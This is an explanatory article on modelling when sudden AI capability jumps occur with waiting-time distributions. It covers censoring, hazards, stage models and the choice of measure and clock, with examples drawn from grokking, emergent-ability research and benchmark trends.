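# Modelling the Timing of Sudden AI Capability Jumps with Waiting-Time Distributions

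## Waiting times, hazards and stages

A waiting-time distribution gives the probability that an event will have happened by any given moment. *Assessing Product Reliability*, an engineering handbook from the US standards institute NIST, traces the methods to nineteenth-century insurance companies. Medical researchers now use the same mathematics for relapse and death. The mathematics also suits artificial intelligence, where some abilities stay near zero for a long time and then appear quickly. A capability jump is a gain, on a stated measure and over a stated interval, that is large relative to the progress just before it. The waiting time runs from a stated start until the jump, and the clock is the unit used to measure it: calendar time, training steps, attempts, compute or research effort.

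A well-studied example comes from very small networks. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a two-layer transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models) on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic that uses only the numbers 0 to 96 and returns to 0 after 96. The network trained on half of all possible equations and was tested on the rest. Within 1,000 training steps it got nearly all the training equations right. It showed very little ability on the unseen ones until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Grokking is this delayed generalisation, which comes long after the network has memorised its training examples.

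The timing of a sudden jump is usually better forecast as a distribution than as a single date. Someone watching the test score at step 50,000 would have seen only a flat line. The wait does follow some regularities. Power and colleagues found that, near the smallest data set that works, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50%. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the delay, with an average error of about 18% on held-back runs. But delays differ by about 20% even between runs with identical settings, and the formula has to be calibrated on runs that have already grokked, which nobody has for a capability that has never appeared.

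### Three kinds of jump

Grokking is a jump within one training run, so its waiting time is naturally measured in training steps. It is convenient to study because a researcher can train the same small network thousands of times and collect thousands of waiting times.

The best score on a task also jumps as attempts accumulate. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, studied 6.8 million solutions to 6,700 tasks, from superconducting materials to Formula 1, including 10,439 algorithms for 385 AI tasks. They call an attempt a record if it beats every earlier attempt on the same task, and they measure the wait between records in attempts. A record may beat the previous best only slightly, so not every record is a capability jump. The same number of attempts also takes much less calendar time on a task that draws a hundred attempts a day than on one that draws two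 a year.

Sometimes a new method advances the whole field. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the frontier of its general capabilities index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability metrics, seemingly driven by reasoning models. This event is slightly awkward to date because the index began to rise faster rather than jumping on a single day. A harder problem is that only a handful of such methods have arrived, and researchers can't rerun history to observe more. Models of field-wide jumps therefore depend much more on their assumptions than models of training runs do.

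### Five waits, worked by hand

In an invented example, one network is trained five times, and waits are measured in thousands of steps. Four of the runs jumped, at 2, 4, 8 and 11. Somebody stopped the fifth at 5, before any jump, because they needed the machine. That run is censored, meaning that observation ended before the jump, so the observer knows only that the wait was longer than 5.

The survival function S(t) is the probability that the jump has not happened by time t. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains the standard way to estimate it, the Kaplan–Meier method. Each time a jump occurs, the method multiplies the running estimate by the share of still-waiting runs that did not jump then.

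| Thousand steps | Runs waiting just before | Event | S(t) just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | jump | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | jump | 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6 |
| 5 | 3 | run stopped | 0.6 |
| 8 | 2 | jump | 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 |
| 11 | 1 | jump | 0.3 × 0/1 = 0 |

The stopped run counts among the waiting runs at 2 and 4 thousand steps, then leaves the count. The drops in S(t) are the probabilities of each wait: 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. The mean wait is therefore 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.3 × 11 = 6.9 thousand steps. Leaving out the stopped run would have given 6.25, and treating its stop as a jump would have given 6.0, so both shortcuts underestimate the wait.

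The same four probabilities give a standard deviation of about 3.4. Dividing it by the mean gives the coefficient of variation (CV), which is 0.5 here. The CV measures how irregular the waits are and has no unit, so it can be compared between waits measured in steps and waits measured in years.

Density and hazard are both rates, and people often confuse them. The density $f(t)$ is the probability of a jump per unit of time, as seen from the start. Over the first six thousand steps S(t) falls by 0.4, an average density of 0.067 per thousand steps. Over the next six thousand it falls by 0.6, or 0.1 per thousand. The hazard, $h(t) = f(t)/S(t)$, is the rate at which the jump occurs at time t given that it has not occurred yet, so it counts only runs that are still waiting. In the first six thousand steps the five runs waited a total of 2 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 6 = 23 thousand steps and produced two jumps,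 a hazard of 2/23 = 0.087 per thousand steps. In the next six thousand the two remaining runs waited 2 + 5 = 7 thousand steps and produced two more, a hazard of 2/7 = 0.29. The density rose by half while the hazard more than tripled. The hazard is the relevant rate for a forecaster who has already waited a while.

Censoring is common in real data, and researchers handle it differently. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) leaves runs that "did not grok" out of its mean delay, though it reports how many runs succeeded. Leaving them out can make the mean much too low. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) ran their plain one-layer network 25 times for 50,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, and only 8 runs crossed 95% test accuracy. Those 8 took 37,350 epochs on average. Counting the other 17 at 50,000 each raises the mean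 to 45,952, which is still a lower bound because those runs would have needed longer.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate also assumes that the reason a run was stopped is unrelated to its waiting time, a condition Clark and colleagues call noninformative censoring. The assumption holds if the operator stopped the run because they needed the machine back. If the operator had stopped it because its curve looked hopeless, the remaining runs would no longer fairly represent it.

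Some waits may never end. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) defines the wait as the first time a chosen quantity reaches a chosen level, and sets it to infinity if that never happens. The paper's simplified network never reaches the target accuracy if the penalty on large weights is too strong. S(t) then levels off above zero and the mean wait is infinite. Power and colleagues found that networks trained on one operation, $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, did not generalise within the training budget, even with 95% of the equations to learn from. A finite run like this can't show whether the wait is infinite or only very long.

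### Waiting without memory

The simplest model of a wait is the exponential distribution. It has one parameter, the rate λ, and the survival function

$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

An exponential waiting time with rate λ has a mean of 1/λ and a median of about 0.693/λ. Its standard deviation equals its mean, so its coefficient of variation (CV) is always 1. Its hazard is λ at every moment, and no other distribution has a constant hazard (NIST, *Exponential*).

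A constant hazard makes the wait memoryless: time already waited carries no information about time remaining. The proof takes one line. The probability of waiting a further t, after s has already passed in silence, is

$$\frac{S(s+t)}{S(s)} = \frac{e^{-\lambda(s+t)}}{e^{-\lambda s}} = e^{-\lambda t},$$

and s has dropped out. Someone rolling a die for a six is in the same position. Twenty failures do not bring the six any nearer, and they do not push it away either. The exponential is what repeated rolling turns into when the rolls are very frequent and the chance on each is very small, which is why it fits a search that tries one thing after another at random and learns nothing from its failures.

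A constant hazard is easy to estimate even with censoring, because it is the number of jumps divided by the total time spent waiting. The five invented runs give 4 jumps in 30 thousand steps, so λ is 0.133 per thousand steps and the mean wait is 7.5 thousand. The Kaplan–Meier mean is 6.9 thousand, and the whole difference comes from the stopped run. A constant hazard assigns that run a further 7.5 thousand steps on average, while the Kaplan–Meier method assigns it 4.5 thousand, the average further wait of the two runs that jumped later. Such assumptions matter more when there is more censoring. The same division applied to the 25 runs of Hampton and colleagues gives a mean of 143,600 epochs, nearly three times the length of the longest run, and only the assumption of a constant hazard supports that number.

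The exponential also looks like a poor fit for the invented data set. It predicts that 45% of runs are still waiting at 6,000 steps, compared with 60% in the table, and that 20% are still waiting at 12,000 steps, compared with none in the table. But the set has only four jumps, so the mismatch could easily be due to chance.

### After a long silence

Suppose a capability has not appeared after twenty years of work. It is correct to conclude that the capability is overdue if the hazard rises over time, or that the field has hit a wall if the hazard falls.

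If the hazard rises with time, the expected remaining wait gets shorter the longer nothing happens. For example, a project might need two stages, where a stage is a step of random duration that must finish before the next begins. Each stage is memoryless with a mean of five years, and outsiders see nothing until both are finished. The hazard starts at zero, because the second stage cannot finish before it has begun, and rises as the first stage becomes more likely to be done. If no jump has occurred yet, the odds that the first stage is done equal the years waited divided by five. After ten years these odds are 2 to 1, so the expected time remaining is two-thirds of 5 years plus one-third of 10, or about 6.7 years, down from 10 at the start.

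If the hazard falls over time, the expected remaining wait grows as time passes without a jump. Under Lindy's law, the simplest case, it grows in proportion to the time already waited. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which concerns how long signals from alien technology might last, derives the resulting distribution. If the expected remaining wait is $a$ times the time already waited, $S(t)$ shrinks like $t^{-(1+a)/a}$, a power law. This distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very long waits are far more common than under any exponential decay. With $a = 1$ and no chance of a jump before year five, the mean wait from the start is ten years, the same as for the two-stage project and for an exponential with a mean of ten. The expected remaining waits under these three models differ only once time has passed without a jump.

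| Years already waited | Years still expected: two stages | Constant hazard | Lindy's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| 40 | 5.6 | 10 | 40 |

The two-stage column never drops below five years. Once the first stage is almost certainly over, only a single memoryless stage remains, so more time without a jump barely changes the figure. Calling a jump "overdue" is therefore a weaker claim than it sounds, even when it is true.

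The records that Yin and Wang collected behave like a falling hazard. In all nine of their domains, the more attempts had passed since the last record, the more attempts the next one tended to take. This pattern can arise even if no individual task gets harder as people fail at it. If a benchmark mixes easy tasks that someone solves within about a year with hard ones that take fifty years, a task still unsolved after ten years is almost certainly a hard one. The expected wait has therefore grown, even though that task's hazard has not changed. It takes many comparable waits, rather than one, to separate these explanations or to tell a falling hazard from a rising one.

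Real hazards also change direction. NIST describes a "bathtub" curve for manufactured products, in which the failure rate starts high, falls to a steady level and then climbs as parts wear out. Clark and colleagues give tuberculosis patients as an example of a hazard that rises and then falls.

### Hidden stages

The two-stage project is a toy example, but real training can also make progress while the error curve stays flat. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sparse parity, the task of deciding whether a few relevant positions in a string of bits hold an even or odd number of ones, without being told which positions are relevant. With three relevant positions out of fifty, there are 19,600 candidate sets. The error stays flat for a long time and then drops sharply, as it would if training guessed sets at random until it hit the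 right one.

Random guessing, however, is memoryless, so the first success is more likely to come on the first try than on any other single try. Across a million trials, Barak and colleagues saw no successes near the start, which is strong evidence against a constant hazard in this setting. According to their theory, the hazard is not constant because training gradually amplifies the right solution long before the error reflects it. They also found that runs from the same starting weights finished at similar times, so the starting weights accounted for much of the spread between runs. A hazard can therefore describe an outside observer's uncertainty even when very little about the timing is left to chance.

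In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) studied a small transformer learning to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence. Between steps 50 and 150 the error barely changed, but the network's attention, meaning which earlier numbers it used for each answer, kept shifting towards the right places. When they gave the network the finished attention pattern at the start, the plateau disappeared. Giving it other finished parts instead did not help. The error could not fall much until the attention pattern was mostly in place.

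This is the idea behind stage models. Several stages must all finish before a jump appears, so the visible wait is the sum of their durations. Very short waits are rare because every stage would have to be quick, and fast stages often offset slow ones, so the CV falls below 1. For k equal memoryless stages, the CV is 1/√k. By this formula, the five invented runs would come from a four-stage process, but four jumps are too few to support that conclusion. Neither experiment shows that the hidden progress comes in separate steps. Attention improved gradually, and the parity runs had a heavy upper tail that a few equal stages would not produce. Stages are a convenient way to represent accumulated progress, whether or not they exist as distinct things inside the network.

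### From a definition to a score

The first step in building a forecast is to define the event by specifying the measure, the size of the gain, the interval over which it must occur, when the wait begins and which clock measures it. It helps to write this definition down before looking at the data, because a threshold chosen afterwards can create the appearance of a jump or hide a real one. The next step is to choose a model based on some reason to expect stages, random search or a mix of easy and hard cases. The model then has to be tested against the observed waits, including censored ones, and perform better than a plain exponential.

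A forecast has to account for the time already passed without a jump. After t units without one, the probability of a jump within the next u units is $1 - S(t+u)/S(t)$. For an invented run with no jump by 6 thousand steps, the chance of a jump in the next 3 thousand is 33% under the fitted exponential and 50% from the Kaplan–Meier table. Scoring these forecasts means recording them in advance for many runs or tasks and comparing them with what happened, including the cases where no jump occurred.

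## Deciding what counts as a jump and which clock to use

Every waiting time depends on which event ends the wait and which clock measures it. Either choice can create a jump, remove one or change how irregular the waits look, and a good statistical fit does not reveal these effects.

### Steady progress and sudden scores

Suppose a task has ten steps and counts as solved only if every step is right. Suppose also that AI systems' per-step accuracy rises two percentage points a year, from 80% to 98% over nine years. If errors on different steps are independent, the chance of solving the whole task is the per-step accuracy raised to the tenth power.

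| Year | Accuracy per step | Ten-step task solved | Natural log of that chance | Hundred-step task solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 11% | −2.23 | under 0.001% |
| 3 | 86% | 22% | −1.51 | under 0.001% |
| 6 | 92% | 43% | −0.83 | 0.02% |
| 9 | 98% | 82% | −0.20 | 13% |

Success on the ten-step task rises by 11 percentage points in the first three years, 21 in the next three and 38 in the last three, although the systems improve at the same pace throughout. The logarithm of the success rate rises by slightly less in each period, so progress appears to speed up on one scale and slow down on the other. The hundred-step score looks much more like a capability appearing from nothing than the ten-step score, which only curves upwards.

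A pass mark hides even more of the gradual improvement. A benchmark that reported only whether ten-step success exceeded 50% would show a failure for more than six years and a pass from then on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general mechanism, in which a continuous score improves smoothly but the benchmark reports only whether it has crossed a threshold.

In 2023, researchers had a well-known dispute over what counts as a jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. This definition in effect used model size as the clock. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps were a mirage caused by harsh scoring. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* describes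 one of their tests. Nobody had claimed emergent abilities for large vision models, whose developers use gentler measures, but when Schaeffer and colleagues scored a vision model harshly, it also appeared to jump.

The mirage argument's arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't settle which measure a forecaster should use. A bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account. If users need all ten steps to be right, the whole-task score matters to them, even when its rise comes from steady per-step progress. The continuous measure, per-step accuracy, is still worth recording because anyone tracking it in year three could have forecast the whole-task score in year nine.

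### Jumps that remain on continuous measures

Some jumps remain under more lenient scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested more than 30 language models they had trained on twelve data sets. Scores on eight of these improved from the start. On the other four, which cover exam questions and mathematical word problems, models stayed near chance until their training loss (their average error in predicting text) fell to about 2.2. The probability that models gave to the right option on the exam questions showed the same threshold. However, scores rose only gradually after the threshold, so it marks the end of a flat stretch rather than an abrupt rise. The Brier score was already improving before the threshold, though Du and colleagues argue that a better Brier score does not always mean better performance.

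Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found a more abrupt change in Pythia, a public family of language models with copies saved throughout training. They examined five sizes with ten random starts each. On one task, continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, the probability of the correct next number stayed very small and then jumped between one saved copy and the next. Those copies are 1,000 steps apart for most of training, so the date of the jump is uncertain by about that much, and the researchers used the midpoint between the two copies. All the models in the two largest sizes learned the task. Some smaller ones had not learned it when training ended at step 143,000, so their waits are censored.

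Averaging can hide jumps like these. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), different grammatical abilities improved at different points in training while the overall training loss fell smoothly. Most of these abilities improved over the same interval on a continuous measure as on accuracy. Averaging over runs can also hide jumps. If each run goes from 0 to 1 at its own moment, the average score at time t is 1 − S(t), a smooth curve that describes no single run. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports a related pattern across model sizes. Runs that differed only in their random start divided into successes and failures, and the proportion of each changed continuously with size.

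A gain may also fail to last. Baherwani and colleagues searched for the first correct answer, assuming that a model would not then lose the ability, and they checked that this held for their tasks. But *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that performance on some tests switched back and forth during training, even when the researchers scored probabilities instead of right and wrong answers. In such cases, the first time a model crosses the threshold and the time it crosses for good would give different waiting times for the same run.

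*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. A forecaster doesn't need that answer as long as different observers would give the event the same date.

### Size in years of earlier progress

The definition of a capability jump does not specify how large the gain has to be. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity by how many years of past progress would have produced the same gain. In computer chess, for example, it counts the improvement in 2007 as just over five years' worth. It describes single advances worth more than about ten years as rare across technologies.

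This unit makes gains in chess ratings comparable with gains in anything else, but AI Impacts acknowledges that extrapolating past progress takes judgement. In the ninth year of the ten-step example, for instance, whole-task success rises by 15 points. That is 2.2 years of progress at the average rate of the previous eight years, 1.2 years at the previous year's rate, and 0.9 years if the analyst uses logarithms and the eight-year average. None of these is large, but an analyst with a threshold of two years would count the rise as a jump only under the first method.

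Measuring jumps in years of progress also doesn't work when a measure starts at exactly zero, because any gain then represents infinitely many years. AI Impacts excludes such cases, giving the example of a new scooter brand, which goes from zero scooters to one on the first day of production. This exclusion is a problem for capabilities that stay at zero for years before appearing. One remedy is to use a finer measure that is already above zero, such as per-step accuracy. Another is to define a jump as an absolute gain fixed in advance, for instance from below 5% to above 50% within six months.

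### A jump in level or a change in slope

Progress can also speed up without any jump. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted a line with one bend to the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The data covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a new best. The best-fitting bend fell on 8 April 2024, when the rate of improvement rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The bent line beat a straight one in 80 to 90% of resampled data sets, depending on the criterion.

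The exact date is more precise than the data allow. The 90% interval for the bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024. If the clock starts in December 2021, when the data begin, the wait could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.7 years. The interval also ends before September 2024, when the reasoning models that seem to have driven the acceleration first appeared.

The method may account for part of this mismatch. The analysts required the two segments to meet, so their fit could show a change in slope but not a jump in level. In April 2026 Epoch AI also tried two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Across the three metrics that had accelerated, this version predicted later data best, and it showed a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as fast. In the trends that Epoch AI published from September 2026 data, the reasoning line starts 4.7 points above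 the older one, which equals about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. Extended backwards, the two lines meet in early February 2024. A fit that requires a continuous line would therefore show a modest jump in September 2024, followed by faster growth, as a bend about seven months earlier.

There may not have been a distinct event to assign a date to. The first analysis did not test a smoothly accelerating curve, which has no break, and several such curves also performed well in the April 2026 report.

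Slopes on the index are also open to objection. *General capability*, a forum post, compares the index to IQ because modelling assumptions set the size of its intervals, so a ten-point gain may not mean the same thing at the bottom as at the top. Stretching one end of the scale can turn steady growth into acceleration, the reverse of what the logarithms did for the ten-step task. Events that depend only on rank avoid this problem. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* measures how long each model stays at the top of the index. GPT-4 stayed there for about a year, while the median stay since then has been about seven weeks. But the gains between leaders have also become smaller, so these are waits for new records rather than for capability jumps.

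### Broad tasks and steady gains

Whether jumps are common outside narrow tests is a separate dispute. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 50% of the time. In the METR data that Epoch AI reproduces, this time horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to nearly 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The figure on the website Globaia is roughly 17 hours for April 2026, but METR considers its measurements less reliable at that length. Success in METR's tests falls steeply as tasks get longer. As the horizon lengthens, models can therefore go from almost never completing a given task to almost always completing it within "just a few years", in the words of MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026).

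Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, looked for the same pattern in ordinary work and mostly did not find it. They took 6,648 text-based tasks from a US government database of occupations and had 41 models attempt examples of them. People with experience of each job then gave 60,845 ratings, and an answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. The log-odds of success were only 0.27 lower for tasks ten times as long, compared with 1.08 lower in METR's data. Starting from 60% success, that would mean a fall to 53% on the work tasks and to 34% on METR's. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks.

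The slope determines how sudden progress looks to someone who does one kind of task. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the task length a model can handle at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. At that pace, success on a typical task would take about 12 years to go from 10% to 90% with their flat slope, but about three years with METR's. They prefer to report that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, because a nearly flat curve can produce a very short doubling time from almost no improvement.

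Neither METR's shortest tasks nor errors in the reported task lengths seem to explain the disagreement. Removing the shortest tasks barely changed METR's slope, and the errors would have to be implausibly large to close the gap. The difference in the kind of task is a more plausible explanation. METR's tasks are mostly software and research problems with definite answers, while the work tasks are more open-ended and each had to fit into one self-contained prompt with an answer of at most 700 words. The newest models in the study date from August 2025, so it can't show whether the pattern held afterwards.

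The study is good evidence that large groups of work tasks did not switch from failure to success together, but much weaker evidence about any single task. Each task had at most two examples, each answered by five models, which is too few to follow one task over time. If a thousand tasks each switched abruptly at a different moment, their average would still rise smoothly. Someone forecasting office work as a whole should probably not model a jump, but someone forecasting a single narrow skill still might.

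### Changing the clock

Suppose every unit of research effort has the same small chance of producing a discovery, however much effort came before. Measured in effort, the wait is exponential and memoryless, with a hazard of λ per unit. Let $r(t)$ be the effort per year and $R(t)$ the total effort spent by year t. Measured in years, the same wait has

$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda R(t)}, \qquad h(t) = \lambda\, r(t).$$

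The hazard per year is the hazard per unit of effort multiplied by the number of units researchers complete in a year. If effort grows, the yearly hazard rises, even though past failures don't make the next unit more likely to succeed. For example, if the hazard starts at 0.05 per year and effort doubles every two years, the hazard reaches 0.10 per year after two years.

| Year | Effort per year | Hazard per year | S(t) with growing effort | S(t) with constant effort |
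|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 32 | 1.60 | 0.01 | 0.61 |

A hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate, not a probability. Growing effort cuts the mean wait from 20 years to 5 and the coefficient of variation from 1 to about 0.49. Under the formula for equal stages, that coefficient would indicate four hidden stages, but this process has only one. Fitting a stage model to a set of such waits in calendar years would therefore give a plausible but wrong number of stages. If the waits look regular in years but exponential in effort, growth in effort explains them without extra stages.

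Calendar time may be becoming a less reliable clock. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed. If a year of research there now achieves what two years used to, a yearly hazard estimated from older data is half what it should be.

An effort clock also has drawbacks. Effort could mean researchers, money or computing power, which grow at different rates. To name a year, the forecaster also has to predict how fast effort will grow, so some of the uncertainty about timing becomes uncertainty about that growth.

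The same is true of training loss, the clock that Du and colleagues used. Plotted against loss, the test scores of their models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters followed nearly the same curve. This clock removes most of the difference between model sizes, which makes the threshold at a loss of 2.2 easy to see. But predicting when a training run will reach that loss requires a separate model.

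### What a fixed budget conceals

Researchers often compare systems by their solved rate, the share of runs that succeed within a fixed budget. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) shows that this can be misleading. The study used a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence item by item and stores information in a fixed-size memory. The network had to recall pairs of items from sequences that were mostly noise. Its accuracy stayed near 3% for hundreds or thousands of steps and then, in successful runs, rose sharply to 90% or more. Within 2,000 steps, the standard network solved the task in 3 of 16 runs, while a version that reads its memory differently solved it in 9 of 16.

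That large difference may partly reflect the training schedule, which steadily reduced the learning rate, and so the size of each adjustment to the network, over those 2,000 steps. When Aquino-Michaels stretched the schedule to 4,000 steps and kept the same 16 random starts, the standard network solved 11 of 16 by step 2,000 and 13 by step 4,000. The original solved rate was a single point on the survival curve, 1 − S(2,000), under a schedule that made late jumps unlikely.

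Survival methods fix only part of this. The Kaplan–Meier estimate correctly treats the 13 unsolved runs as waits of more than 2,000 steps, but it can't show how those runs would have gone under the longer schedule, because the schedule changed the hazard.

The modified network kept an advantage under equal schedules. All 16 of its runs succeeded with the longer schedule, and across a wider set of experiments its hazard per step was about six times as high as the standard network's. But each of its steps also takes about six times as long to compute, and the ranking reverses when the clock is computing time rather than steps. In the time the modified network needed to solve 9 of 16 under the original schedule, the standard network solved 14 with a constant learning rate, and the modified network solved 13 with a constant learning rate.

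At high learning rates, the accuracy of many runs collapsed below chance. Collapse is a competing risk, meaning an event that prevents the one under study. Aquino-Michaels counted these runs as censored at the moment of collapse, which assumes that collapse is unrelated to when a run would otherwise have jumped. The paper lists this assumption as a limitation.

### A checklist before fitting

A second observer should be able to find the same jumps, on the same dates, from the written definition alone. Before fitting a model:

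1. Name the measure, and record a continuous version of it beside any pass-or-fail score.
2. Check whether the jump remains with different prompts, without worked examples in the prompt, and on easy and hard questions separately, as *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends.
3. State what the measure averages over: questions, tasks, runs or models.
4. Fix the size of the gain and the interval in which it must occur. If the size is in years of earlier progress, state which years and which scale set the earlier rate.
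5. Choose between a jump in level and a change in slope, and give a range of dates if the data don't support a single one.
6. Decide how long the gain must last to count.
7. Fix the start of the wait and the main clock, and record a second clock, such as compute or research effort, so that others can convert the waits.
8. For each case without a jump, record when observation stopped, why it stopped, and whether the planned stopping point affected the process itself.

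## When a gamma distribution is justified

Forecasters often choose the gamma distribution, which has a shape and a rate parameter, for a wait that they think involves several steps. When the shape is a whole number k, it is the Erlang distribution, which describes the total duration of k independent, memoryless stages with the same rate. Interpreting the shape as a number of stages therefore assumes that AI research proceeds through stages of this kind, one after another.

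### From equal stages to a formula

Suppose each stage has rate λ, so it lasts 1/λ on average. For two stages to finish at time t, the first must finish at some earlier moment s and the second must take the remaining t − s. Multiplying the two densities and adding up over every possible s gives

$$\int_0^t \lambda e^{-\lambda s}\,\lambda e^{-\lambda (t-s)}\,ds = \lambda^2\, t\, e^{-\lambda t}.$$

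The s cancels in the exponents, so every way of dividing the time between the two stages is equally likely, and the integral only contributes the length t. Adding a third stage in the same way turns t into t²/2. After k stages the density is

$$f(t) = \frac{\lambda^k\, t^{k-1}\, e^{-\lambda t}}{(k-1)!}.$$

The survival function comes from counting. The jump has not happened by time t if fewer than k stages have finished. When stages follow one another at a constant rate λ, the number finished by time t has a Poisson distribution with mean λt, so

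$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{(\lambda t)^j}{j!}.$$

The mean wait is the sum of the stages' average durations, k/λ. The stages are independent, so the variance of the wait is the sum of their variances, k/λ². The standard deviation is therefore √k/λ and the CV is 1/√k.

Early on, the exponential term is close to 1, so the density grows as $t^{k-1}$. The chance that the jump has happened by time $t$ is about $(\lambda t)^k/k!$. With three stages, halving a short deadline cuts the chance of meeting it to about an eighth.

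The jump occurs only when the last stage finishes, so the hazard is λ multiplied by the probability that exactly k − 1 stages have finished, given that the jump has not occurred. With two or more stages, the hazard starts at zero and rises slowly towards its upper limit, λ. With three stages, it is 3% of λ at a tenth of the mean wait, 53% at the mean and 72% at twice the mean.

### Why early arrival becomes unlikely

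Take three stages that average five years each, for a mean wait of 15 years. A tenth of that is 18 months, when λt is 0.3. The chance that all three stages have finished by then is

$$1 - e^{-0.3}\,(1 + 0.3 + 0.045) \approx 0.0036,$$

or about 0.4%. A single memoryless stage with the same 15-year mean gives $1 - e^{-0.1}$, or 9.5%.

| Stages | CV | Within a tenth of the mean wait | Within half the mean | More than twice the mean |
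|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9.5% | 39% | 14% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.8% | 26% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.4% | 19% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.02% | 11% | 3% |

This is the best argument for using a stage model in AI forecasting. Anyone who thinks that several separate advances are still missing should give very early arrival a low probability, because every one of them would have to come quickly. The difference still matters over a normal planning period of five years, in which the chance of arrival is 8% with three stages and 28% with one.

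*What's a good probability distribution family*, a forum thread about forecasting AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can), contains a proposal of this kind. One commenter calls the log-normal (a bell curve on a logarithmic time scale) a good first guess, but says its tails are too small at both ends. The commenter lists the Erlang among the alternatives, describing it as the answer to "by when will k Poisson events have happened?"

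The Erlang fixes only the early tail. As t approaches zero, its density falls as a power of t, more slowly than the log-normal's, so it gives more probability to very early dates. At late dates its density shrinks exponentially, faster than the log-normal's. Someone who also wants more probability on very long waits would do better with the log-logistic, also suggested in the same reply, because it has power-law tails at both ends.

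The reply's guess is that even the best possible forecast would beat a simple family like these by only one or two bits of log score, where each bit means doubling the probability given to what actually happened. The choice among simple families can make a bigger difference. If the jump came within a tenth of the mean wait, the one-stage forecast would have given that outcome 26 times as much probability as the three-stage one, a difference of nearly five bits.

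Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen recommend a very different curve in their working paper on AGI, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes in its announcement *New Paper*. They favour a Pareto distribution, the power law that Lindy's law also produces, and conclude that it supports short-term strategies more than a less skewed curve with the same median would. The two arguments don't directly conflict, because Fallenstein and Mennen were predicting an earlier event, the moment when people will know clearly how much progress is left. A stage model with a fixed k assumes that this moment has already come.

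### What each assumption means for research

The derivation assumes a fixed number of stages that occur in strict order, with independent durations and the same constant rate, measured on a steady clock. AI research probably violates all of these assumptions to some degree, but some violations matter much more than others. The table compares five versions of a wait for three possible advances, each with a mean of 15 years.

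| Version | CV | Chance within 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three equal stages in strict order | 0.58 | 0.4% |
| Three equal advances pursued at the same time, all needed | 0.64 | 0.5% |
| One stage averaging 12 years and two averaging 1.5 | 0.81 | 1.3% |
| Equal stages averaging either 2 or 8 years, with even odds | 0.90 | 2.1% |
| Three advances pursued at the same time, any one enough | 1 | 9.5% |

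The assumption that the advances come in strict order matters least. Research groups rarely wait to solve one problem before starting on the next, but working on all three together barely changes the early probability of a jump, as long as the jump needs all three advances. The probability changes greatly if any one of them would be enough. Two forecasters who agree on a list of three promising advances can therefore differ by a factor of more than 20 on the probability of a jump in the next 18 months, depending on whether they assume it needs all three or just one.

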